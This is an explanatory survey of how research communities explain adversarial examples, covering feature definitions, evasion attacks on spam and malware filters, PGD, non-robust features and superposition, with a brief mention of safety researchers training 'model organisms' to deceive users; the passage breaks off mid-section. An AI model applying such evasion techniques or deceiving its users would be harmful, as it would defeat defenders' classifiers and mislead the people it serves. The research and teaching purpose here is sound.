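# How research communities reached different conclusions about the same AI phenomena

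## The research communities and the concepts they share

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Since about 2012 most of it has relied on neural networks, which researchers understand poorly. They can build a system that labels photographs or writes essays and still be unable to explain why it succeeds on one input and fails on the next. Several research communities are trying to explain this behaviour. A research community is a set of researchers who publish in the same places, write papers together, cite one another and share a vocabulary. One person can belong to more than one community.

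The robustness, interpretability, AI safety and academic natural language processing (NLP) communities often study the same phenomena. They have disagreed about why a tiny change to an image can fool a model, when a model is relying on the wrong cue, and whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. They have also disagreed about how to study the internals of a language model and whether to trust the reasoning it writes out. Some of these disagreements are about facts, while others arise because two groups use the same word with different meanings or had different research goals. It takes some work to tell which kind a disagreement is.

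### Training, activations and benchmarks

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as labelling a photograph "cow" or "horse". A neural-network classifier takes the picture as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights (also called parameters), applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the intermediate results, called activations. If a layer puts out 500 numbers for a picture, one can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space, the activation space of that layer. "Direction" in that space has its ordinary geometric meaning.

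Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The training program runs the network on labelled examples, computes the loss (a number that is large when the outputs are far from the labels), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. The whole process, from random weights to finished model, is a training run. Language models learn in much the same way, except that the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. "Scale" refers to the number of parameters and the amount of data and computation used.

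A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets different groups compare their models. Researchers usually get the test items by randomly splitting one collection into training and test parts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a high score on such a test doesn't show whether a model learned the intended rule or another rule that happens to work on that collection. If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, a model that detects grass will score well at detecting cows. Only test images that differ systematically from the training images, such as cows on beaches, would expose the problem.

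### Four communities

Robustness researchers study how a model behaves when its inputs differ from its training data, especially when someone has altered them deliberately. The study of deliberate alterations, called adversarial machine learning, began in computer security. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed how to get spam past a filter by changing a few words. The filters were linear, meaning that they added up a weight for every word and compared the total with a threshold. A spammer could get past them by misspelling the words most indicative of spam or adding words typical of legitimate mail. Researchers in this field met at security workshops and at a 2007 workshop of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine-learning conferences. Their experiments used spam filters, detectors of malicious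 PDF files and, later, images of handwritten digits.

A second group came to the subject while trying to find out what deep networks learn. Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2014, looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected visible changes to the object or its background, but found changes that the eye could hardly detect. Biggio's group had arrived at nearly the same technique while trying to evade malware detectors. After 2014 the work grew quickly, much of it at machine-learning and computer-vision conferences, and researchers came to test mostly classifiers trained on photograph collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Biggio and Roli complain, citing many examples, that the newcomers kept rediscovering what security researchers already knew.

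Academic NLP is much older than either group. Its researchers want computers to handle human language, and many also want to know how much linguistic structure a model learns. They publish at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They study language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, using datasets that isolate a single linguistic skill, such as making a verb agree with a distant subject.

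AI safety researchers ask whether increasingly capable AI systems could act against the people who build and use them, possibly with catastrophic results, and how to prevent it. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that many of those who took up interpretability came from outside machine learning because they accepted arguments that language models pose an existential risk. The community's publishing habits also differ sharply from those of NLP. Until mid-2023, its interpretability researchers shared most of their work on blogs, chat servers and two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Some even argued against publishing because the findings might speed up dangerous capabilities. A training programme called MATS has been a main way into the community since 2021. AI safety researchers run their tests on the most capable language models they can access and on models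 they train specially to misbehave.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network between input and output, overlaps with both. It has two branches. NLP interpretability has had its own ACL workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, while mechanistic interpretability grew out of AI safety and a 2020 series of articles on vision networks. Their methods are so similar that Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by how the lead authors entered the field rather than by technique. Researchers often study small language models, or even "toy" networks with a handful of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used toy networks and appeared in a web series by the AI company Anthropic. It was published alongside comments from researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI who had replicated parts of the work, a check that conference reviewers rarely attempt.

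### What a test system can show

A test system is the model, dataset or task on which researchers study a phenomenon. AI safety researchers also use the term "model organism", borrowed from biology, where researchers study species such as fruit flies to learn about animals in general. A safety researcher builds a model organism by training a model to show a particular behaviour, such as deceiving its user under known conditions, and then checks whether a detection method finds it. The researcher knows the right answer because they installed the behaviour, but an installed behaviour may differ from one that arises on its own.

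Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested how far findings about one model apply to others in a deliberately easy case, the Pythia family of language models. He used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In each model he looked for attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that attend mostly to the previous token. These heads appeared at a similar point in training across runs and sizes, after roughly 1,000 steps (two billion tokens), but their location in the network was much less consistent. A claim about when these heads form therefore has a fair chance of holding for another model in the family, and a better chance than a claim about which layer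 they are in.

All of those models had the same general design and the same training data. The communities usually study systems that differ far more. A spam filter and an ImageNet network have almost nothing in common beyond being classifiers, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what their toy results imply for real networks. When two communities report different conclusions, the first possibility to consider is that each is right about its own test system.

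### One cow, three features

The word "feature" causes more trouble between these communities than any other. Suppose a classifier must label a photograph of a cow in a meadow as +1 for "cow" or −1 for "no cow".

In robustness research a feature is a function that takes in the picture and returns a number. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give the standard definition. They scale each function *f* to have mean zero and variance one over the data, and call it ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

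E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ,

where *x* is the picture, *y* its true label and E the average over the data. Suppose *f* returns +1 for pictures with grass and −1 for the rest. If half the pictures show cows, 90% of the cow pictures contain grass and 10% of the others do, then the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and "grass" is a 0.8-useful feature. It is also robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change δ to every picture:

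E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A change too faint to see will not turn a meadow into a beach, so a sensible grass function passes the robustness test. Another function might respond to a faint pixel pattern that happens to appear with cows as often as grass does. It would also score 0.8 on untouched pictures, but it would be a useful, non-robust feature, because an adversary who can insert or erase the pattern could make the function wrong every time and lower its average score to −1.

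An interpretability researcher who speaks of a feature in the same photograph usually means a direction in activation space. On this view the activations of some layer are approximately a sum,

*x*(cow) · *W*(cow) + *x*(grass) · *W*(grass) + …,

in which each *W* is a fixed direction and each *x* measures how strongly the corresponding property is present. Strictly, Elhage and colleagues treat the feature as a property of the input and the direction as the network's way of representing it, though in practice the word slides from one to the other. They knew the robustness definition, cited Ilyas and colleagues for it, and found that it did not suit them. Any function at all would count, including "cat plus car", which looks to them like a mixture of two features. They also considered "a property that humans can understand" and dropped it, because a network might discover something useful that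 nobody yet understands. They settled, without much attachment, on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular.

People who study spurious features use "feature" in a plainer sense, to mean an attribute of the data, such as the grass in a photograph of a cow. Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed why such attributes matter in 2018, using an image-labelling system. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reproduces the system's output. The system labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two photographs of cows by the sea.

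Researchers using these different meanings can easily describe the same thing in different ways. Grass is a useful and robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, but it is also the textbook example of a spurious feature. A network may also have a clear grass direction in its activations but not use it to identify cows. One researcher could then correctly report that the network has a grass feature, while another correctly reports that it does not rely on grass.

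### Jingle and jangle

Such vocabulary invites two mistakes that psychologists have named. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they differ because their names do. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the first to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the second to Truman Kelley, who gave the example of "intelligence" and "achievement" in 1927. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) offers newer cases from personality testing. Two questionnaires are both presented as measures of "orderliness", but one includes the item "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything". The item "I finish whatever I begin" is used to measure both "grit" and "conscientiousness".

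The word "feature" can lead to a jingle error. The cow on the beach also illustrates the jangle error. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists four current names for the problem in that example: the three in its title and "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. Geirhos and colleagues add "dataset bias" and, from animal psychology, "unintended cue learning". They describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

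But merging terms too eagerly would be a mistake. In *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, Güss and Powell (2026) argue that psychology's many names for fast and slow thinking ("System 1", "automatic", "intuitive" and so on) amount to two ideas. Part of their evidence is that a language model rated the definitions within each group as very similar, from 0.73 to 0.97 out of 1. But they never compared the fast group with the slow one, so perhaps any two definitions of a kind of thinking would score about as high. *Beyond redundancy* adds that psychologists look for jangle errors more than for jingle errors, because their statistical tools are good at finding overlap, and can therefore mistake a real distinction for a redundant one.

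### Words, evidence and priorities

Disagreements between communities come in three kinds, and each needs a different remedy.

Two communities disagree only about words when they would predict the same result for every experiment. Their disagreement disappears if each replaces the contested term with its own definition. This can easily happen in AI research, where terms such as "hallucination" and "value alignment" have competing definitions, according to *Rigor in AI* (2025). A shared term can also hide a disagreement, as *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues "artificial general intelligence" does.

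A divergence over evidence is one that an experiment could settle, at least in principle. In security research, for example, Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that the most aggressive attack they could devise got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a non-linear detector, and they guessed that the non-linearity protected it. Biggio's group thought the attack was the wrong one. They built another that followed the classifier's gradient, the direction of change in the input that moves the output fastest, and it defeated non-linear classifiers too. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov then used this attack themselves and showed that detectors like their own were vulnerable.

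The third kind of divergence is over what matters. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that flips a label, which is a sensible measure of a network's sensitivity. Biggio and Roli object that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change. They would set a limit on the size of the change, let the attacker do the most damage possible within it, and plot accuracy as the limit increases. Both measurements can be correct for the same network, and more data won't show which one matters. Wulff and Mata similarly allow that different constructs in psychology may serve different, legitimate purposes.

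Sorting a dispute in this way assumes that both sides are talking about the same phenomenon, and a shared name is poor evidence that they are. A better criterion is that their claims concern the same observable behaviour and that researchers could test both claims on the same system, even if nobody has yet. The claims of the security researchers and Szegedy's group meet this criterion, because both groups described classifiers whose answers change after a small, deliberate change to the input, and either group's attack would run on the other's network. "This model relies on grass to recognise cows" and "this model has a grass direction in its activations" do not meet it, even when both are about the same model and the same photograph. The first predicts mistakes when cows are on beaches and the second predicts a pattern of activations, so one can be true without the other. The criterion is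 harder to apply when a claim concerns something nobody can observe directly, such as whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In that case one has to ask what each side would accept as a sign of it.

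## Explanations of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The security researchers and Szegedy's group arrived at nearly the same technique for making these inputs but defined the problem differently. Researchers have since offered at least three kinds of explanation for why models get them wrong.

### One effect, several definitions

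In security the starting point is a person with a goal. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013, considered a classifier that computes a score *g*(*x*) for each file and calls the file malicious if the score is zero or more. The attacker has a malicious file *x*⁰ and looks for a version *x* that will

minimise *g*(*x*) subject to *d*(*x*, *x*⁰) ≤ *d*max.

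The distance *d* represents how difficult or damaging the changes are for the attacker. A spammer, for example, can alter only so many words before the message loses its meaning. Someone disguising a PDF file can add content but can't easily delete it. The attacker pushes the score as low as possible because a defender could catch a file that barely passes by moving the threshold a little. An attacker who cannot inspect the filter can collect similar files, train a substitute filter on them and attack that instead.

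Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had no attacker in mind. They picked a wrong label *l* and looked for the smallest change *r* that would produce it:

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

where *f* is the classifier and ‖*r*‖, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. They succeeded on every image they tried. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel was enough to bring a network's accuracy down to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, and any explanation has to account for that.

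Later researchers working on images mostly set a maximum size for the changes, such as 8/255 of the brightness range for any pixel, and measured how much damage an attack could do within that limit. This has the same form as the security definition, but the limit now represents what a person would fail to notice instead of what an attacker has the resources to do.

Text allows no such limit, because readers can see any change to a word, whereas a pixel can change by as little as one part in 255. NLP researchers therefore replaced the condition on size with a condition on meaning. They count a text as an adversarial example if a misspelling, synonym, paraphrase or added sentence changes the model's answer but would not change a human reader's. A film review would be an adversarial example if replacing "terrible" with "dreadful" switched a classifier's answer from "negative" to "positive".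 The spammer's word limit was already close to this idea. The condition on meaning is harder to check, because a computer can calculate ‖*r*‖ but someone has to judge whether a paraphrase kept the meaning. Attacks are also harder to compute, because following a gradient leads to points that correspond to no actual text.

### The security objection

Many papers on small image changes gave security as their reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) judged the research by that standard and thought it fell short. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may add a change of limited size. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling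 case. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get it past a copyright detector, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping. A malware author can write any program that has the intended effect. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. The usual measures of size are also poor proxies for what people see, since shifting a whole picture by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change.

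Evidence from practice supports the same conclusion. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, report that actual attackers use simple tactics and that security practitioners have not prioritised defences against sophisticated ones. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, add that many of these threats don't justify making a model robust, because an attack is unlikely or a better remedy exists outside machine learning.

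The best-known reply is *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the objection. The paper concedes that the limit on size does not match real threats and that a model which withstands small changes may still fail in realistic conditions. But it argues that a model which fails on small changes will almost certainly fail in realistic conditions too. It also gives two reasons that have nothing to do with attackers. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. The gap between people and machines on these images is also enormous, which suggests that the two make decisions differently.

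*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes a similar defence, treating resistance to small changes as the foundation for other kinds of robustness, partly because nobody can formally define when two inputs mean the same thing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call such resistance necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and describe even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved.

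Whether the "almost certainly" in the reply holds depends on the attacker. The claim is plausible for an attacker who controls every pixel of the input, but it has little bearing on one who can cover a stop sign with a bag. Otherwise the two sides agree on most of the facts and differ over whether a well-defined problem is worth solving when attackers pose a different one. The objection matters much less to researchers who want to know why networks fail. Small changes interest them because those changes would not affect a person.

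### Flaws of the model

The oldest explanations attribute adversarial examples to a flaw in the trained model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem, although people had thought it was peculiar to deep networks. The paper attributed the problem to local linearity, meaning that close to any given input, a network behaves much like a weighted sum of the input's pixels.

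A weighted sum is vulnerable because many small changes to its inputs can add up to a large change in the score. If the weights are *w*, a change *r* to the input moves the score by *w* · *r*. Suppose there are 10,000 pixels, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each pixel by 0.01. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight gains 0.0001 per pixel, or 1 in total. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the total is typically about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The attacker's change therefore has about a hundred times the effect of the random one, although both are the same size and equally hard to see. Szegedy's group observed this gap between adversarial changes and random noise.

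Their measurements also fit the account. The average change needed to defeat a linear digit classifier was 0.062, about the same as for two networks with two hidden layers (0.058 and 0.065). When they penalised large weights heavily, the linear classifier withstood changes of up to 0.14, but its test error rose from 7.4% to 20%. Ilyas and colleagues, who favour a rival explanation, object that some adversarial examples lie where the network is not locally linear, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

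A second explanation is based on high-dimensional geometry. If points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, and a flat cut divides the sphere into two equal halves, two random points are about 1.4 apart, but a typical point is only about 0.01 from the cut. No curved boundary that divides the sphere equally would keep points farther away. In 2018 and 2019 several groups proved similar results, showing that for certain distributions of data every possible boundary passes close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier could be robust on them, however well it was trained. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is one example of continuing theoretical work on how widespread the vulnerability is.

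The weak point of the geometric explanation is its assumption about the data, because photographs do not fill the space of possible pixel values evenly. Ilyas and colleagues also note that people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. One of their own classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, was 70.9% accurate under an attack that reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero. Geometry may still limit how robust a classifier can be, but the ordinary classifier was far below that limit.

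The third account attributes adversarial examples to irregularities in the decision boundary, the surface in input space where a classifier's answer changes. Szegedy and colleagues described "pockets" of wrong answers that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. Tanay and Griffin developed a related idea in 2016. They argued that real images occupy something like a thin sheet in the space of all pixel values, and that training only fixes where the boundary cuts the sheet. Away from the sheet, the boundary can tilt until it runs almost alongside the sheet, so that a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. They considered this a form of overfitting that better training methods should reduce.

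The security researchers had noticed the same lack of constraint but treated it as a nuisance. Biggio and colleagues observed that the training data provide little evidence about regions without examples, so the score there can be almost anything. An attack that ended up in such a region might not work against the real filter, so they added a term to their formula that pulled the attack back towards files resembling legitimate ones.

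*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bug" for an adversarial example that exploits a blind spot specific to one set of trained weights. Such an example reveals something about that model but nothing about the world. This view is attractive because it agrees with common sense, since an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda and the network that labels it as something else is wrong.

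### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples may exploit real patterns in the data. In their terms, a faint pixel pattern that accompanies cows is a useful feature because it predicts the label, but a non-robust one because a small change can erase it. Standard training rewards a classifier only for correct labels, so the classifier will use any useful feature it can find. Training does not favor features that people recognize, such as ears and a tail, over the faint pattern. An adversary who erases the pattern therefore fools the classifier by removing real evidence.

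The argument needs such patterns to exist in ordinary photographs, where nobody can see them. To show that they do, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, as far as possible, nothing else could be learned:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they chose a target label. In one version the target was random. In the other it followed a fixed rule that moved every class to the next, so that, say, every dog received the target "frog".
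3. They computed a small change that made the classifier assign the target label to the image. The program took 100 steps along the gradient and could never stray more than 0.5 from the original in L2 norm.
4. They stored the altered image with the target as its label. To a person, the new training set is a collection of nearly untouched photographs with wrong labels.
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on this set alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

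The second classifier labelled 63.3% of the test photographs correctly with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, and a classifier trained normally scored 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, the results were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. These results are evidence that adversarial changes do more than exploit accidents in the first classifier, because otherwise the second should have learned nothing about real dogs and frogs.

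The fixed rule gives lower scores than random targets but stronger evidence. With random targets, each change might add a little visible evidence for the target, such as a hint of frog in a picture of a dog, and the new classifier could learn from that. Under the fixed rule, every image labelled "frog" plainly shows a dog, so a classifier that learned from what people can see would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero on the test. The new classifier could reach 43.7% only by learning something else that was present in both the altered pixels and real frogs.

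They also ran the experiment in the opposite direction, starting from a classifier made robust by adversarial training, which means attacking the network throughout training and teaching it the correct label for each altered image. For every training photograph, they adjusted an unrelated one until its activations in the robust classifier's second-to-last layer were close to those of the first. The resulting images kept mostly the features that this classifier used. A classifier trained on them in the ordinary way scored 85.4% on normal test images and 48.2% under an attack of size 0.25. One trained the same way on the original photographs scored 4.5% under the same attack. Only the training images differed, so part of the vulnerability must have come from the data.

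A small calculation shows how a feature can be both informative and fragile. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a case in which each class follows a normal distribution and the best classifier weights every measurement by its average divided by its variance. In an invented example, measurement A averages 1 for cows and −1 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement B averages only 0.1 and −0.1, but with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best classifier gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 40, and is right about 99% of the time. An adversary who can move each picture by 0.15 applies nearly all of that change to B and cuts the accuracy to about 33%. A classifier that ignored B would score about 84%, and 80% under attack. B does differ between cows and other things, and using it is a mistake only if the classifier must also withstand such attacks, which was not a requirement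 in its training.

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because that standard is human. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. They grant that other causes may also produce adversarial examples, and cite some built by Preetum Nakkiran that use no predictive pattern. They also admit that their formal definition of a non-robust feature is broader than they intend, since it would include a mixture of a robust feature and a useless one.

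### Superposition

Interpretability researchers studied the problem by examining the network's internal representations. In their work, a feature usually means a direction in activation space. A layer of 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need to represent many more features than that. It can do so by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly changes the reading of every feature that overlaps with it.

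Elhage and colleagues noticed that superposition gives an adversary a way to attack a network. Their toy network compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the list. Without superposition, the weights that rebuild the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only that feature affects the result. With superposition, they are more like (1, *e*, −*e*, *e*, …), where each *e* is a small, unwanted overlap with another feature.

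Suppose *m* other features each overlap the target by *e*. If an adversary changes their activations by δ₁, δ₂, …, δ*m*, the reading of the target moves by

*e*δ₁ + *e*δ₂ + … + *e*δ*m*.

(Where an overlap is negative, the adversary lowers that feature instead of raising it.) The total change has a limited L2 norm, *h*. The best way to use it is to spread it equally, which gives each feature a change of *h*/√*m*. The target then moves by

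*m* × *e* × *h*/√*m* = *h* × *e* × √*m*.

With *e* = 0.1, *m* = 100 and *h* = 0.3, each overlapping feature changes by 0.03 and adds 0.003 to the target's reading, so together they move it by 0.3. Applying the whole 0.3 to one overlapping feature would move the reading by only 0.03. Changing the target feature itself by 0.3 would also move the reading by 0.3, so in this case changing the overlapping features is as effective, and it leaves the target feature unchanged. Combining the two methods raises the total to about 0.42. With 10,000 overlapping features, changing them alone would move the reading by 3.

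Ordinary inputs seldom cause harmful interference between features, because only a few features are active at a time. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that networks can learn a negative bias, a constant that cancels small false readings. But this protection works only for the amount of interference that ordinary data produce. An adversary can activate features in combinations that never occur naturally, and can do so again at the next layer. The change to the input would look like noise because it consists of many features related only by their overlap with the target.

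The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with features in place of pixels. Superposition adds a reason for the unwanted weights, one that may remain even with more data. If features are rare enough, overlapping them can be the best solution for a network of limited size, even with unlimited training data. The vulnerability would then be a side effect of an efficient design rather than a flaw.

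Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what the best attack on a classifier should look like. Suppose the network reads the score of each class along a direction *w*, and an adversary wants to turn a truck into a car. In their simplified network, the adversary should change the inputs that belong to any class *i* in proportion to

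*w*(*i*) · (*w*(car) − *w*(truck)).

If all the directions are at right angles, this is zero for every class except car and truck. If they overlap, the best attack also alters the evidence for horses and ships.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. Each input lists some evidence for every class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total, so the researchers could recalculate the correct label after any attack. The network had to pass everything through fewer numbers than there were classes. Standard attacks, which did not use the formula, changed the inputs in nearly the way it predicted (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When the network had as many numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct label. Superposition is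 therefore enough to cause the vulnerability, though the researchers add that it may not be necessary.

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, but they hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in real networks. Gorton and Lewis go further and take seriously the possibility that it is the main cause, though they acknowledge that nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a real network to test this.

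The account also conflicts with that of Ilyas and colleagues, although both are about "features". For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is fragile because of how it appears in the pictures, so it is fragile in any network that uses it. For Stevinson and colleagues, fragility depends on how a network stores the feature. The same feature could be robust in a network that keeps its direction separate from those of other features, and fragile in a network that doesn't.

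### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in what they imply about transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. If adversarial examples exploit accidents of one training run, they should rarely transfer. Szegedy and colleagues already had evidence against the simplest version of this idea. Examples made for one of their digit networks fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, and examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time, while stronger random noise fooled neither. Local linearity can account for this if two models learn similar weights from similar data. The geometric account has more difficulty. It implies that in every model a large share of the images are close to an error, but does not explain why the same change should reach an error in two different models.

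On the non-robust-features account, transfer should depend on whether two models use the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples. On the superposition account, transfer should depend on whether two networks arrange their features in the same way, apart from an overall rotation. Correlations in the data would push networks towards the same arrangement, and Stevinson and colleagues found that transfer in an artificial task rose from 5% to 98% as the correlations became stronger. Both accounts trace transfer to the data, so finding that models trained on similar data share adversarial examples is little evidence for one account over the other. A better test would be whether adversarial examples transfer between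 two networks that rely on the same patterns but store them differently.

Adversarial training should help on almost any of these accounts, but its expected drawbacks differ between them. If it corrects pockets of error, it need not reduce ordinary accuracy and might even improve it. Szegedy and colleagues saw a hint of this on handwritten digits, where a small network trained with adversarial examples mixed in had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for one trained with a standard penalty on large weights. If adversarial training stops a network from using real but fragile evidence, ordinary accuracy should usually fall, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 95.3% to 90.8%. Ilyas and colleagues add that robust training should need more data, since it discards part of the information in each picture.

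Superposition also implies a loss of accuracy, in this case because a network that avoids overlaps between features has room for fewer of them. Such a network should also be easier to interpret, because fewer features share each neuron. A wider network should recover much of the lost accuracy, because the extra dimensions would let it keep its features apart. Extra width would not help in the same way if the lost accuracy came from patterns that are fragile in the images themselves.

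The last prediction concerns what a new network can learn from the perturbations alone. If adversarial examples are bugs, it should learn nothing about the real classes. The relabelling experiment is strong evidence against that view as a complete explanation. The non-robust-features account predicted the result, but it is less clear whether superposition does. A feature that overlaps with "frog" inside one network may have nothing to do with frogs, so interference alone gives no reason to expect a second network to learn to recognise real ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in their own right. That would explain the result, but only if the circuits that interfere with "frog" also carry information about real frogs.

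## Experiments that compare the explanations of adversarial examples

The explanations disagree about whether an attack exploits a real pattern in the data, an accident of one trained model, or superposition, the way a model packs its features together. Real patterns, unlike accidents, should carry over to other models, so researchers have tested whether attacks transfer and what a new model can learn from them. Neither test settles the role of superposition, which researchers have studied mainly by changing how features are packed and measuring the effect on robustness.

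### Attacks that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to build adversarial examples that contain no real patterns. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps along the gradient towards a target label without exceeding a fixed limit. Steps that turn a dog into a plane may well make the picture bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky, and blue is real evidence of a plane. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starts and looked for the change that would

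minimise L(*f*, *x*, target label) + the average over *i* of L(*f*ᵢ, *x*, true label),

where L is the loss, *f* is the network under attack and the *f*ᵢ are the ten others. The first term pushes *f* towards "plane", while the second keeps the other ten at "dog".

On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, Nakkiran's attack fooled its target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as PGD (99.6%). He then tested both sets of images on a newly trained network that had not been used to make them. The PGD images fooled it 52.1% of the time, while his own fooled it only 0.8% of the time.

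Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, using the fixed rule that gives each altered image the label of the next class. A network trained on PGD examples labelled 23.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 2.5% for a network trained on Nakkiran's own examples. The second network had instead learned the relabelling rule from the visible content of the images, and gave 75.9% of the test photographs the label of the next class.

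In a further test, Nakkiran removed fragile patterns from the data. The pictures were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of them had the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained ResNet18, a standard image network, until it reproduced nearly all the training labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. The network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

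Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed that some adversarial examples could be bugs, and they accepted these results in a published reply. They pointed out that fixing bugs would not remove the adversarial examples that exploit real patterns. They added that the examples that failed to transfer were also the ones from which models learned nothing, as expected under their account. The exchange did not settle how common each kind is. Nakkiran thinks that ordinary PGD finds features, but that bugs are abundant if one looks for them.

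### Training without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They built a training set that contained only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier and trained networks on it in four ways. One was supervised training, which uses labels. The other three use only the images. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden parts, and diffusion removes added noise. For each method, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could sort images using the network's activations, then divided that accuracy by the accuracy after training on ordinary images.

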